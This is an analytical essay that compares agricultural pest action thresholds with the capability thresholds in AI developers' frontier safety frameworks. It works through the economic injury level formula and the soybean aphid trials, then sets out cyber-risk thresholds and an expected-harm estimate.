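# Setting AI Capability Thresholds: Lessons from Pest Action Thresholds

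## What pest thresholds and AI capability thresholds are

An action threshold is the level of a measured quantity at which people take a planned action. In farming, the quantity is usually an insect count, and the grower sprays only when the count reaches the threshold. Entomologists proposed this rule in 1959, and agricultural advisers still publish such thresholds. Companies that build the most capable AI models adopted a comparable method in 2023. A company describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. It then tests its models for that ability and strengthens its precautions when a model has it.

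Pest thresholds and AI capability thresholds serve much the same purpose. A precaution uses resources, and the harm it guards against may never come. Someone who weighs the two afresh each time can easily act out of habit or put off acting. Fixing a level in advance removes some of that discretion. The basis for the level differs a good deal between the two fields. A pest threshold can be calculated from quantities that agronomists measure in the field, whereas an AI threshold is a written description of a danger, mostly of a kind that has not yet occurred.

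### Two pest densities

The agricultural rule comes from *The Integrated Control Concept*, a 1959 paper by the entomologists Stern, Smith, van den Bosch and Hagen. According to Pedigo, Hutchins and Higley (1986), in *Economic Injury Levels in Theory and Practice*, the paper was a response to excessive and inappropriate use of insecticides. Stern and colleagues described the consequences: insects became resistant, pests rebounded after treatment, other pests replaced the ones that died, residues remained, and the insecticides killed non-target species. Under their scheme, a farmer tolerates some insects and sprays only when the loss justifies the expense. In 1934, the entomologist Pierce had already asked whether all insect attack counts as damage, and whether control is worthwhile below the point where it does.

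Stern and colleagues defined two pest densities. The economic injury level is "the lowest population density that will cause economic damage", where economic damage means enough injury to justify the cost of control. At this density, the loss a treatment would prevent equals the cost of the treatment. The economic threshold is the density at which to act to keep a growing population from reaching the injury level. It is normally lower than the injury level because a spray takes time to arrange and to work.

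People have confused the two ever since. Pedigo and colleagues complained that many writers called the injury level a threshold, and that others coined rival terms, such as "action threshold", sometimes for levels set by feel rather than calculated from an injury level. Usage still varies. *Pest Management Decision-Making* (Alston, 2011), for instance, uses "action threshold" for exactly the density that Stern and colleagues named the economic threshold.

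Later researchers also distinguished injury from damage. Injury is what the insect does to the plant, and damage is the measurable loss of yield, quality or appearance that results. Injury does not always cause damage. For example, a soybean crop that loses a little leaf area may yield as much as before. Pedigo and colleagues used the term "damage boundary" for the level of injury at which loss begins. The economic injury level is always at or above this boundary.

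### The formula and a worked example

The 1959 paper contained no equation for economic damage, so nobody could calculate an injury level from it, and the first calculated levels appeared more than a decade later. One of the early general formulas came from Norton, who applied it to a nematode that attacks potatoes. Pedigo and colleagues split Norton's term for loss per pest into two and arrived at the form that advisers still teach:

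EIL = C / (V × I × D × K)

- C is the cost of the treatment, for example in dollars per acre.
- V is the market value of a unit of the crop.
- I is the injury that a given density of the pest causes, such as the share of leaf eaten or the number of fruits spoiled.
- D is the loss of crop for each unit of injury.
- K is the proportion of the injury that the treatment prevents, in practice usually the share of the pests it kills.

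The product of the four terms below the line is the money that treatment saves for each unit of pest density. Dividing the cost of treatment by that saving gives the density at which treatment saves as much as it costs. Seiter (2018), in *Integrated Pest Management*, illustrates the terms with an imaginary beetle that feeds on apples. Each beetle on a tree spoils 5 apples (I), each spoiled apple means half a pound of lost fruit (D), a pound sells for $1.50 (V), and an insecticide that costs $20 a tree (C) prevents 90% of the damage (K). Treatment therefore saves about $3.38 per beetle, and the injury level is 5.9 beetles per tree. Below that level, the spray costs more than the apples it saves are worth.

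Plant Health Exchange's *Thresholds*, a set of slides by Whitney Crow of Mississippi State University, gives the calculation for the corn earworm, a caterpillar that attacks soybean. Growers sample it by swinging a net through the crop and counting the larvae caught in 25 sweeps. The calculation combines I and D into a single figure, a loss of 0.17 bushels an acre for each larva per 25 sweeps. At $9 a bushel, that loss is worth $1.53. If spraying costs $20 an acre, the injury level is 20 ÷ 1.53, or 13.1 larvae per 25 sweeps.

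Crow leaves out K, which is the same as assuming the spray kills every larva. With a spray that kills 90%, treatment saves only $1.38 per larva and the injury level rises to 14.5. The level rises because a treatment that saves less of the crop is worth its cost only in a heavier infestation. Growers dislike risk and expect nearly complete control, so advisers seldom recommend a treatment that would leave enough insects to cause appreciable loss. Pedigo and colleagues say this is why entomologists often drop K.

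The same slides include a grid of prices and costs, from which the following values come.

| Soybean price | Spray costs $10 an acre | Spray costs $20 an acre | Spray costs $30 an acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 a bushel | 9.8 larvae | 19.6 larvae | 29.4 larvae |
| $9 a bushel | 6.5 larvae | 13.1 larvae | 19.6 larvae |
| $12 a bushel | 4.9 larvae | 9.8 larvae | 14.7 larvae |

The injury level doubles if the cost of the spray doubles, and halves if the price of soybeans doubles. The level differs sixfold between the top right and bottom left corners, even though the insect and the plant are the same.

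Prices are easy to look up, but the biological terms are less certain. Pedigo and colleagues cite two studies of another soybean caterpillar that used the same techniques at the same location but under different environmental conditions. Their estimates of yield loss per insect differed by a factor of two. If the earworm's 0.17 bushels were twice the true loss, the injury level would rise from 13 larvae to 26, the same change that doubling the cost of spraying would cause. The calculated level of 13.1 is therefore less precise in the field than its decimal place suggests.

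The economic threshold is looser still. Pedigo and colleagues point out that it is really a time, the latest date when treatment can still prevent economic damage, and that pest numbers are only an index of that time. The threshold is set below the injury level because the pest keeps feeding while someone decides to spray, sprays, and waits for the spray to work. For a fast-growing pest such as the soybean aphid, entomologists have derived the gap between the two levels from measured population growth. Often they lack the data and set the threshold at a fixed fraction of the injury level. In CropWatch's *The Economic Injury Level and the Economic Threshold in IPM*, the entomologist Tom Hunt gives 80% for bean leaf beetle, and Seiter mentions 75% as a common rule of thumb. At 75%, a grower would spray for earworm at about 10 larvae. Hunt also warns against simply raising or lowering a published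 threshold when the market changes, because an adviser needs to know how it was set before adjusting it.

### Frontier safety frameworks

The AI counterpart of a pest threshold is a capability threshold, a described ability of a model that triggers stronger safeguards, reporting or a halt. Developers publish policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, that link these thresholds to safety measures. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

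The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, compares capability thresholds with two main alternatives. Thresholds based on the computing power used for training are easy to measure but are a poor guide to danger. Risk thresholds, which specify a probability and size of harm, track danger most directly, but nobody can estimate risk reliably for AI. The Forum presents capability thresholds as a compromise between the two, and developers have mostly chosen them.

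METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish such policies and set thresholds for severe risk. Four more companies have joined since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve developers with a published policy. Nine had capability thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had policies without capability thresholds.

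Thresholds have also entered law and official guidance. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier above what the model has reached. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to meet these rules, while keeping its older framework as the foundation.

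The companies revise their policies often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists version 3.1, from April 2026, as the latest. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but was still applying it in September.

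Most of these policies have four parts, the first of which is a named capability. Developers choose this capability using threat models, which are plausible accounts of how a model could lead to catastrophe. In the version of its policy that METR surveyed, Google DeepMind identified the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and set each threshold at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. The most common subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Anthropic's current list has four entries: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems in positions where they could carry out sabotage, and automated research and development.

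Developers use tests, which they call evaluations, to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. An evaluation shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do, so seven of the twelve policies in METR's survey commit to elicitation, which means trying to draw out the most a model can do. The policies vary in how firmly they tie a threshold to an evaluation result. METR found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible. Anthropic states that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

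If a model crosses a capability threshold, the policy calls for safeguards. Some restrict use, such as filters that block dangerous requests or limits on who gets access. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the filters. In METR's count, all twelve developers had measures to restrict use and eleven had measures to protect weights. Nine had conditions under which they would stop deploying a model, and eight had conditions under which they would stop developing one.

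Finally, someone has to decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make both decisions. They also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body within the company's governance.

OpenAI's handling of a model named Astra in the summer of 2026 illustrates these parts. Under OpenAI's two thresholds, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier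 of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, reported that after several days of evaluations the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI tightened security around the model, extended automatic monitoring to all of its work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not meet the new requirements. After more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, reported that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI had therefore begun applying the safeguards because it could not rule out the capability, more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra had it.

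### How the parts correspond

The table matches the parts of a pest action threshold to those of an AI capability threshold. The matching is an interpretation and comes from neither the pest literature nor the AI literature.

| Pest threshold | AI capability threshold | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Pest density, e.g. larvae per 25 sweeps | Described ability of a model | Partial: usually words, with no common unit |
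| Scouting the field | Evaluations with elicitation | Close |
| C, cost of treatment | Cost of safeguards in computing, delay and lost use | No counterpart in setting the threshold |
| V, value of the crop | Value of the lives and property at stake | No counterpart: severity in words, no price |
| I, injury per pest | Extra help the ability gives an attacker, or extra scope for a model to do harm itself | Partial: threat models describe it |
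| D, loss per unit of injury | Harm that follows from that help or scope | No measured counterpart |
| K, share of injury prevented | Effectiveness of safeguards | Partial: developers test it, but it does not move the threshold |
| Economic injury level | Level of risk at which safeguards just repay their cost | No counterpart |
| Economic threshold | Lower trigger ahead of the dangerous level | Partial: some frameworks have one |
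| Spray | Safeguards | Close |
| Grower | Company executives and board | Partial: most of the possible harm falls on others |

In the pest formula, a higher treatment cost (C) raises the level at which to act. AI developers derive their thresholds from the danger alone, although safeguards also impose burdens. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored, in addition to delays to research. Companies consider such burdens later, when they decide what to do. Anthropic, for example, has committed to explaining in regular Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. A soybean grower has already weighed the benefits of treatment against its cost before sampling the field, whereas an AI company must still make a similar judgment after a threshold is crossed,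 and so keeps some of the discretion that a threshold is meant to remove.

If developers were asked to supply the missing terms, they would face a difficulty similar to one that entomologists did not overcome. Pedigo and colleagues excluded most medical pests from the method because human life and health have no market price. Seiter also excludes mosquitoes that carry malaria, because no level of infection is tolerable. The harms in AI frameworks seem closer to malaria than to soybean losses. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, for example, concerns events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse, which indicates how severe they are but doesn't put a value on the harm. Aviation regulators set numerical limits on risk, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that they can draw on accident data and well-understood failures, and AI developers have little of either.

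The grower pays for the spray and owns the crop, so a break-even calculation suits the grower. Even so, critics of the injury level objected that it leaves out pesticide residues, resistance and effects on neighbouring fields. An AI company pays for its safeguards, but other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe, so a break-even level based on the company's own accounts would be far too high. Anthropic also warns that a developer that pauses alone may leave AI development to others with weaker protections. Its current policy therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. If an argument about competitors' risks plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

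The pest formula also assumes that spraying will still work after a grower has counted too many insects. For many plant diseases the only useful controls come before infection, so Pedigo and colleagues saw little value in learning afterwards that the pathogen had passed its injury level. AI safeguards fall between the two cases. A company can add a filter to a model already in use, but it cannot take back stolen weights. This is a reason to act before a model reaches the dangerous level, as growers do when they follow an economic threshold. Google DeepMind has recently moved in this direction. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, describes new Tracked Capability Levels that trigger assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant but before the model reaches a Critical Capability Level. The lower trigger is positioned like an economic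 threshold, but to set it on the same grounds, the company would need to know how fast the capability is growing and how long the safeguards take to put in place.

I and D are the hardest terms to replace. Entomologists obtain them by exposing plants to known numbers of insects, or by imitating the injury, and then measuring the yield. Pedigo and colleagues list this slow research as both a drawback and a strength of the method, since it ties the number to the biology of the pest and its host. AI developers cannot run a similar experiment by releasing a dangerous model in a small area and measuring the harm.

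## Soybean aphid: a spray threshold derived from field trials

The soybean aphid is a small sap-feeding insect from Asia. Scientists confirmed it in North America in August 2000, and within a few years it was the most serious insect pest of soybean there. Entomologists measured how much an infestation reduces yield and how fast aphid numbers grow. Based on these measurements, state university extension services advise growers to spray when a field averages 250 aphids per plant, at least 80% of the plants have aphids, and numbers are still rising.

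### Measuring the loss

*Economic Threshold for Soybean Aphid* (Ragsdale, McCornack and colleagues, 2007) pooled 19 trials that entomologists ran under a common protocol between 2003 and 2005. Nine were in Minnesota, six in Iowa, and one each in Michigan, Nebraska, North Dakota and Wisconsin.

A single aphid count predicts injury poorly, because 500 aphids that stay for three weeks take far more sap than 500 that disappear after two days. The researchers therefore measured exposure in aphid-days. One aphid-day is one aphid on a plant for one day, so 100 aphids on a plant for ten days make 1,000 aphid-days.

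Each trial compared seven treatments. In six, the researchers sprayed when the plants reached a target exposure, which ranged from zero (plots kept as clean as possible) to 16,000 aphid-days. In the seventh, they never sprayed. Every treatment had at least four plots. Aphids colonised the plots naturally, except in Nebraska, where the team placed infested leaves by hand. The researchers counted aphids on whole plants through the season and harvested the two middle rows of each plot. They expressed the yield as a percentage of the yield in that trial's cleanest plots, which let them combine results from fields with different soils, weather and soybean varieties.

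Yield fell linearly with aphid exposure, by 6.88% for every 10,000 aphid-days (95% confidence interval 5.94% to 7.82%). Exposure accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in relative yield. Even the least-exposed plots averaged 1,567 aphid-days, but these came mostly before flowering, and in earlier work spraying at that stage had made no measurable difference to yield.

The slope of this line replaces I and D in the injury-level formula. In one of the paper's mid-range cases, spraying costs $9.92 an acre and the field yields 50 bushels an acre at $6 each. Spraying therefore costs 3.3% of the crop's value, and the plants lose that share of their yield after about 4,600 aphid-days. A population growing at the average rate has reached 559 aphids per plant by then, which is the injury level for that field.

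Ragsdale and colleagues repeated the calculation for 36 combinations of cost, price and yield. The injury levels ranged from 275 to 1,399 aphids per plant and averaged 674 ± 95. That margin includes the spread among the 36 combinations but not the uncertainty in the yield line, which would by itself move the average to roughly 590 or 780.

### Why the trigger is lower than the injury level

The trigger is lower than the injury level so that growers have time to book a sprayer or wait out bad weather before the aphids reach that level. Ragsdale and colleagues allowed seven days for this.

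They then worked backwards from the injury level. In the unsprayed plots, aphid numbers rose by an average of 13.8% a day, which doubles a population in about 5.4 days. Seven days before it reaches 674, such a population stands at 273 aphids per plant. The general rule is:

trigger = injury level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

It works for any quantity that grows by a constant factor, as long as someone has measured the doubling time.

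Ragsdale and colleagues write that they used a mean doubling time of 6.8 days for the conversion, but that would give a trigger of 330. Their 273 comes from the mean growth rate, which corresponds to a doubling time of 5.4 days. The two averages differ because a few very slow populations pull up the mean doubling time more than they pull down the mean growth rate. Going from the recommended 250 to 674 takes 1.43 doublings, which is 9.7 days at 6.8 days per doubling and 7.7 days at 5.4.

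Individual fields differed far more than that. In 2003, a year of widespread outbreaks, aphids in four of the five Minnesota trials doubled every 2.7 to 3.6 days. In the 2005 Iowa trials, doubling took 8.2 to 13.4 days. The table shows the rule's results across this range for an injury level of 674, rounded to the nearest ten aphids per plant.

| Doubling time | Trigger with 3 days' lead | Trigger with 7 days' lead | Trigger with 10 days' lead |
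|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 days (fastest trial) | 310 | 110 | 50 |
| 5.4 days (from mean growth rate) | 460 | 270 | 190 |
| 6.8 days (mean doubling time) | 500 | 330 | 240 |
| 13.4 days (slowest trial) | 580 | 470 | 400 |

Faster growth or a slower response lowers the trigger. At the fastest rate, aphids go from 250 to 674 in under four days, so a grower who took the full week to spray would be late. In about a third of the 19 trials, aphids grew fast enough to pass 674 within a week. Koch, Hanson and colleagues (2025) warn Minnesota growers in *Managing soybean aphid* that they may have less than seven days to spray when the weather is warm and predators are scarce.

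A trigger of 110 would cover the fastest fields, but growers would then spray many slow ones unnecessarily. Waiting also improves the forecast, because an average population takes four to six weeks to grow from 1 aphid per plant to 100, and predators, disease or heavy rain may end it in that time. Those weeks account for only 15% of the exposure needed to reach the average injury level, so a grower loses little by waiting.

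The figure of 250 is older than the paper. Entomologists chose it after the 2003 outbreak, using six of the 19 trials. Varenhorst, Dunbar and Bachmann explain in *Why the 250 Threshold is Still Appropriate for Soybean Aphids* that entomologists kept 250 because it fell within the margin of the new result, 273 ± 38, and was easier to remember. Seiter describes 250 as 273 rounded down, which reverses the order of events.

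### The dispute over lower triggers

Researchers had proposed lower thresholds before the 2007 paper. In 2005, Olson and Badibanga calculated that spraying at three aphids per plant gave the highest return. They used a growth rate from the laboratory, where aphid numbers can double in 1.5 days. Ragsdale and colleagues rejected the result because weather and natural enemies slow population growth outdoors. Under the lead-time rule, a doubling time of 1.5 days would by itself lower a seven-day trigger to about 27 aphids per plant.

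Catangui, Beckendorf and Riedell (2009), in *Soybean Aphid Population Dynamics, Soybean Yield Loss*, proposed separate injury levels for three stages of crop growth. Their infestations were much heavier than those in the 2007 paper, peaking at up to 21,626 aphids per plant, compared with at most 4,275 in the 2007 paper's unsprayed plots. Eleven entomologists, ten of whom had co-written the 2007 paper, responded in the same journal with a *Comment on "Soybean aphid population dynamics, soybean yield loss"* (O'Neal, Johnson and colleagues, 2010).

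Rising crop prices, which lower the injury level, caused a longer argument. The 2007 average assumed soybeans at $5.50 to $6.50 a bushel, but by 2008 Iowa State University was publishing calculations for $15. In *Soybean Aphid Thresholds* (2013), Kelley Tilmon, an extension specialist in South Dakota, said people often asked her whether the threshold should come down. University entomologists suspected that sellers were encouraging the idea. Koch, Hanson and colleagues told growers that "retail profits, not science" might be behind some of the lower thresholds they were hearing, though they named no seller. At least one seed company, Pioneer, sided with the universities. Its *Managing Late-Season Aphids in Soybeans* repeats Iowa State's case against a lower threshold, including a misprint of 654 for 674.

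That case comes from *Reviewing Decision Thresholds for Pest Insect Control*, in which Tollefson, O'Neal and Rice (2008) reported a new calculation by Ragsdale for soybeans at $15 a bushel, a spray at $8 an acre and a yield of 50 bushels. The injury level fell to 452, still above the trigger of 250, so they left the trigger unchanged. In *Scouting soybean aphids*, a planthealth.info page for growers, the Wisconsin entomologist Eileen Cullen added that the lead time would shrink to three or four days.

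The figure of 452 is hard to reconcile with the published equations. With those inputs, spraying costs only 1.1% of the crop's value, and the equations give an injury level of about 160 aphids per plant, well below the trigger of 250. Varenhorst and colleagues ran the equations with 2016 prices, when soybeans sold for about $10, and obtained injury levels from 280 to 600 and triggers from 113 to 243. It seems that a trigger of 250 left no lead time when soybeans sold for $15, and that keeping it must be justified on other grounds.

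The universities' main answer was the damage boundary, the point where loss begins. Varenhorst and colleagues put it at about 485 aphids per plant and said injury levels below that had no practical value because nobody can detect a loss there. Five of their own six injury levels fell below it. In a joint statement in July 2016, which Hodgson excerpted in *The economics of soybean aphid*, entomologists from ten universities called it "faulty logic" to lower the spray threshold because of prices when the biology had not changed. They advised growers to treat 250 aphids per plant as fixed.

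This answer is weaker than it looks, because a loss can be too small to detect and still be worth preventing. According to the 2007 yield line, a crop has lost about 2.7% of its yield by the time aphids reach 485 per plant, or 1.4 bushels an acre on a 50-bushel field. Ragsdale and colleagues could not measure differences of around one bushel in any of their trials, but at $15 a bushel the loss comes to about $20 an acre, more than twice the price of the spray.

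A better argument is that many small populations never become large. CropWatch's *Soybean Aphid Scouting and Management* reports that many Nebraska fields stay below about 100 aphids per plant through August. In Iowa, counts rarely passed 250 in 2004 or 2006. A grower who sprays at 100 pays to treat these fields and kills the predators that were limiting the aphids, so new arrivals can multiply unchecked. The injury-level calculation leaves this out because it is based on the assumption that the population will keep growing.

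Field trials support that argument, within the limits of what they can detect. In Iowa in 2005 and 2007, plots sprayed at 250 aphids per plant yielded more than unsprayed plots. Plots sprayed at much lower densities, from just over 10 aphids per plant, needed several sprays and yielded no more than those sprayed at 250. *Probability of cost-effective management of soybean aphid* (Johnson, O'Neal and colleagues, 2009) compared strategies in Iowa, Michigan and Minnesota over the same three years. Scouting and spraying at the threshold was more likely to pay than a preventive spray at flowering, even after including a scouting cost of $8 an acre. Six of the paper's nine authors had helped to derive the threshold, so this was not an independent test.

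The trigger depends on aphids growing at field rates, so it might fail where predators are missing. *What is the Economic Threshold of Soybean Aphids* (2011) describes a test of this in 2008 and 2009, in which entomologists grew soybeans in cages that kept natural enemies out. The aphids took about seven days to go from 250 to the injury level, the same lead time Ragsdale and colleagues had allowed. Plants sprayed at 250 yielded 99.93% as much as plants kept free of aphids.

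The universities have not changed the threshold since. In July 2026, Varenhorst, Rozeboom and colleagues still used a scouting method based on it to tell South Dakota growers when to act (*Soybean aphid populations have reached economic threshold*).

### When the spray stops working

Like Crow's earworm calculation, the 2007 equations leave out K, the share of injury that a treatment prevents. The trials used lambda-cyhalothrin, one of the pyrethroids, a class of cheap insecticides that growers had used against the aphid since the early 2000s. Aphids have since evolved resistance to them. *Management of Pyrethroid-resistant Soybean Aphids* (Koch, Knodel and colleagues, 2025) reports confirmed resistant populations in Minnesota, Iowa and both Dakotas, and poor results for every pyrethroid in a 2024 trial in North Dakota. In laboratory tests described in *Association of voltage-gated sodium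 channel mutations with field-evolved pyrethroid resistant phenotypes*, killing half of the aphids from problem fields took about 4 to 48 times the concentration of lambda-cyhalothrin that killed half of a susceptible strain.

As with the earworm, a weaker spray raises the injury level. If K falls to 0.5, the level doubles from 674 to 1,348. The aphids do as much harm at 674 as they did before, but at that density this spray costs more than the damage it prevents.

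Spraying sooner does not make up for a weak spray, because the aphids recover too quickly. At the average growth rate, a population that loses half its members is back to its old size in 5.4 days, whereas one that loses 90% needs about 18. The survivors are mostly resistant, and since soybean aphids reproduce without mating in summer, their offspring inherit the resistance. Pyrethroids also kill the aphids' predators. Resistance may speed up population growth as well. *Evidence of enhanced reproductive performance and lack-of-fitness costs among soybean aphids* compared aphid lines and found that resistant aphids had no biological disadvantage and reproduced better.

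The one real advantage of an earlier trigger would be time to spray again if the first attempt failed. If a grower takes seven days to spray, four more to discover that the spray failed, and another seven to spray with something else, the lead time is 18 days. The rule then puts the trigger at about 66 aphids per plant, low enough that many fields would reach it without ever needing treatment. The four-university bulletin instead recommends keeping the trigger at 250, starting with an insecticide from another class, and checking the field three to five days later. The laboratory tests suggest that this should work, since the resistant aphids were no harder to kill with insecticides that act in a different way.

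Switching insecticides changes the cost of control, C, as well as K, the share of injury prevented. *Developing a decision-making framework for insect pest management* (Dean, Niemi and colleagues, 2020) gives Iowa prices for 2018. Including application, a pyrethroid cost about $14 an acre, an organophosphate $17, and sulfoxaflor $33. Sulfoxaflor is a newer insecticide that spares more of the predators. If the organophosphate works fully, it is a better buy than the pyrethroid once the pyrethroid prevents less than about 80% of the injury. If sulfoxaflor works fully, it is a better buy than the pyrethroid once the pyrethroid prevents less than about 40%.

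Growers may not notice the problem for some time. Dean and colleagues modelled places in Iowa with a high risk of outbreaks, where aphids exceeded the threshold in 43.5% of trials and reduced yield by an average of 12.7% when they did. A single preventive pyrethroid spray earned more on average than no treatment until the chance of resistant aphids reached 48%. Until then, a grower could keep using pyrethroids at a profit while making resistance more common.

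### Who issues the number and who applies it

Extension entomologists publish the threshold, but they cannot make anyone follow it. The grower decides whether to scout and when to spray, pays for the treatment, and bears the loss if aphids damage the crop. Ragsdale and colleagues cite a 2005 survey in which 66% of respondents correctly identified the threshold.

Growers and universities have the same interests on most points. Soybean growers' organisations in Iowa, Minnesota and North Dakota helped pay for the 2007 trials, and neither group gains from a wasted spray. A retailer does gain from one, so growers have reason to be wary of a retailer's threshold. That doesn't show that the threshold is wrong.

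Growers and universities have different interests when spraying harms other farms. A grower already spraying herbicide can add an insecticide for little more than the price of the product, and may see it as cheap insurance. But winged aphids carry resistance to other fields, and Potter, Koch and colleagues remind growers that poor resistance management harms other farmers too. When crop prices rose, the universities kept the trigger at 250, citing resistance and the loss of predators among their reasons, so the threshold now reflects some harms that the original calculation left out.

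## Cyberattack capability: deriving an AI threshold from expected harm

The soybean aphid threshold began with a measured loss of yield. The nearest AI equivalent to that measurement is an estimate of the extra harm that a model skilled at cyberattacks would cause each year. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put this at about $68 billion if anyone could use the model. They chose most of the inputs themselves, for illustration. They also proposed a common trigger for all developers, but based it on a test of what models can do rather than on the dollar figure.

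### How the companies word their thresholds

Anterola and colleagues started from the published policies of three developers, which they considered too different to compare or audit.

| Developer and level | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
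| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks given only a general goal |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold |

OpenAI describes an ability, while Google DeepMind describes a consequence, so a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind also compares the model's help with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's cyber thresholds give no point of comparison. Google DeepMind's wording is close to an expected-harm calculation, except that it puts no number on "severe". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI's High level is vague and that a model might greatly strengthen human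 attackers before it automates anything.

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic included a cyber category for models that could greatly enhance or automate destructive attacks, but said that neither the exact threshold nor the safeguards were clear yet. It dropped the category in version 3.0, in February 2026, without settling either. A month earlier, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) had counted Anthropic among seven developers with cyber thresholds.

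Newer documents have changed little. Anthropic still has no cyber threshold in version 3.4, though it addresses the specific thresholds in laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 in separate documents. The Google DeepMind wording above comes from version 3.0. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps a critical level for cyber and adds lower, tracked levels only for other risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the new laws, repeats the High and Critical descriptions almost word for word as its second and third tiers. The main change is that the second tier now refers to the help a model gives small organisations. OpenAI used the 2025 wording when it declared Astra Critical in September.

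These differences mattered for two models from April 2026. In a test on a simulated corporate network, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on this test, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that could require a response.

### The calculation

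To put such thresholds on one scale, Anterola and colleagues convert them into money. For each type of attack:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They subtract the harm expected without AI and add up the differences across all types of attack. They then multiply the total by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's service. It is lower if the developer restricts access and higher if the developer publishes the weights, because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

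Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals make 10,000 attempts a year on small firms, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to 1.5%, the expected harm rises to $30 million, so AI adds $10 million. If the developer then cuts exposure to a tenth by limiting the model to vetted customers, AI adds $1 million.

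The subtraction requires a baseline. Anterola and colleagues use a world without AI, but when Google DeepMind decides whether a risk is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do. If equally capable models with few safeguards are already available, its own release adds little risk. This is a reasonable way for one company to judge one release, but it would not work for a common threshold, because every developer could point to the others' models and conclude that its own made no difference.

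### From a $500 billion baseline to $68 billion

The paper's baseline is $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figure comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who combined a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals and data on worldwide security spending. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled $16.6 billion, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

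They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack, from mass fraud by unskilled criminals to operations by states. For extortion of large companies, for example, criminals make 50,000 attempts a year, half succeed, and each success does $4 million of harm, for a total of $100 billion. AI adds 10% more attempts, of which 60% succeed, so the added harm is $12 billion. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the added harm across all ten types is $67.9 billion with public access. The next table gives the results for other kinds of release, in billions of dollars a year.

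| How the developer releases the model | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public access | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public access with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted customers only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Internal use only | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Anterola and colleagues compare these results with the $1 billion figure in Senate Bill 53. They acknowledge that the match is loose, since the law refers to damage from a single incident, whereas the table gives annual totals that consist mostly of small crimes. The limit is also strict, at 0.2% of the $500 billion baseline. Nobody could detect a rise that small in a total that is uncertain by a factor of ten.

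### What the entomologists measured and this model assumes

The aphid injury level is based on a line fitted to measured yields, but Anterola and colleagues call their parameter values "author-calibrated priors", meaning starting estimates they chose themselves. The overall baseline draws on surveys and the 60% success rate on the network test. The authors chose the attempts, success rates and losses in the ten baseline rows so that the total would be $500 billion. They cite no measurement for the share of attempts that AI adds, which ranges from 2% to 20%.

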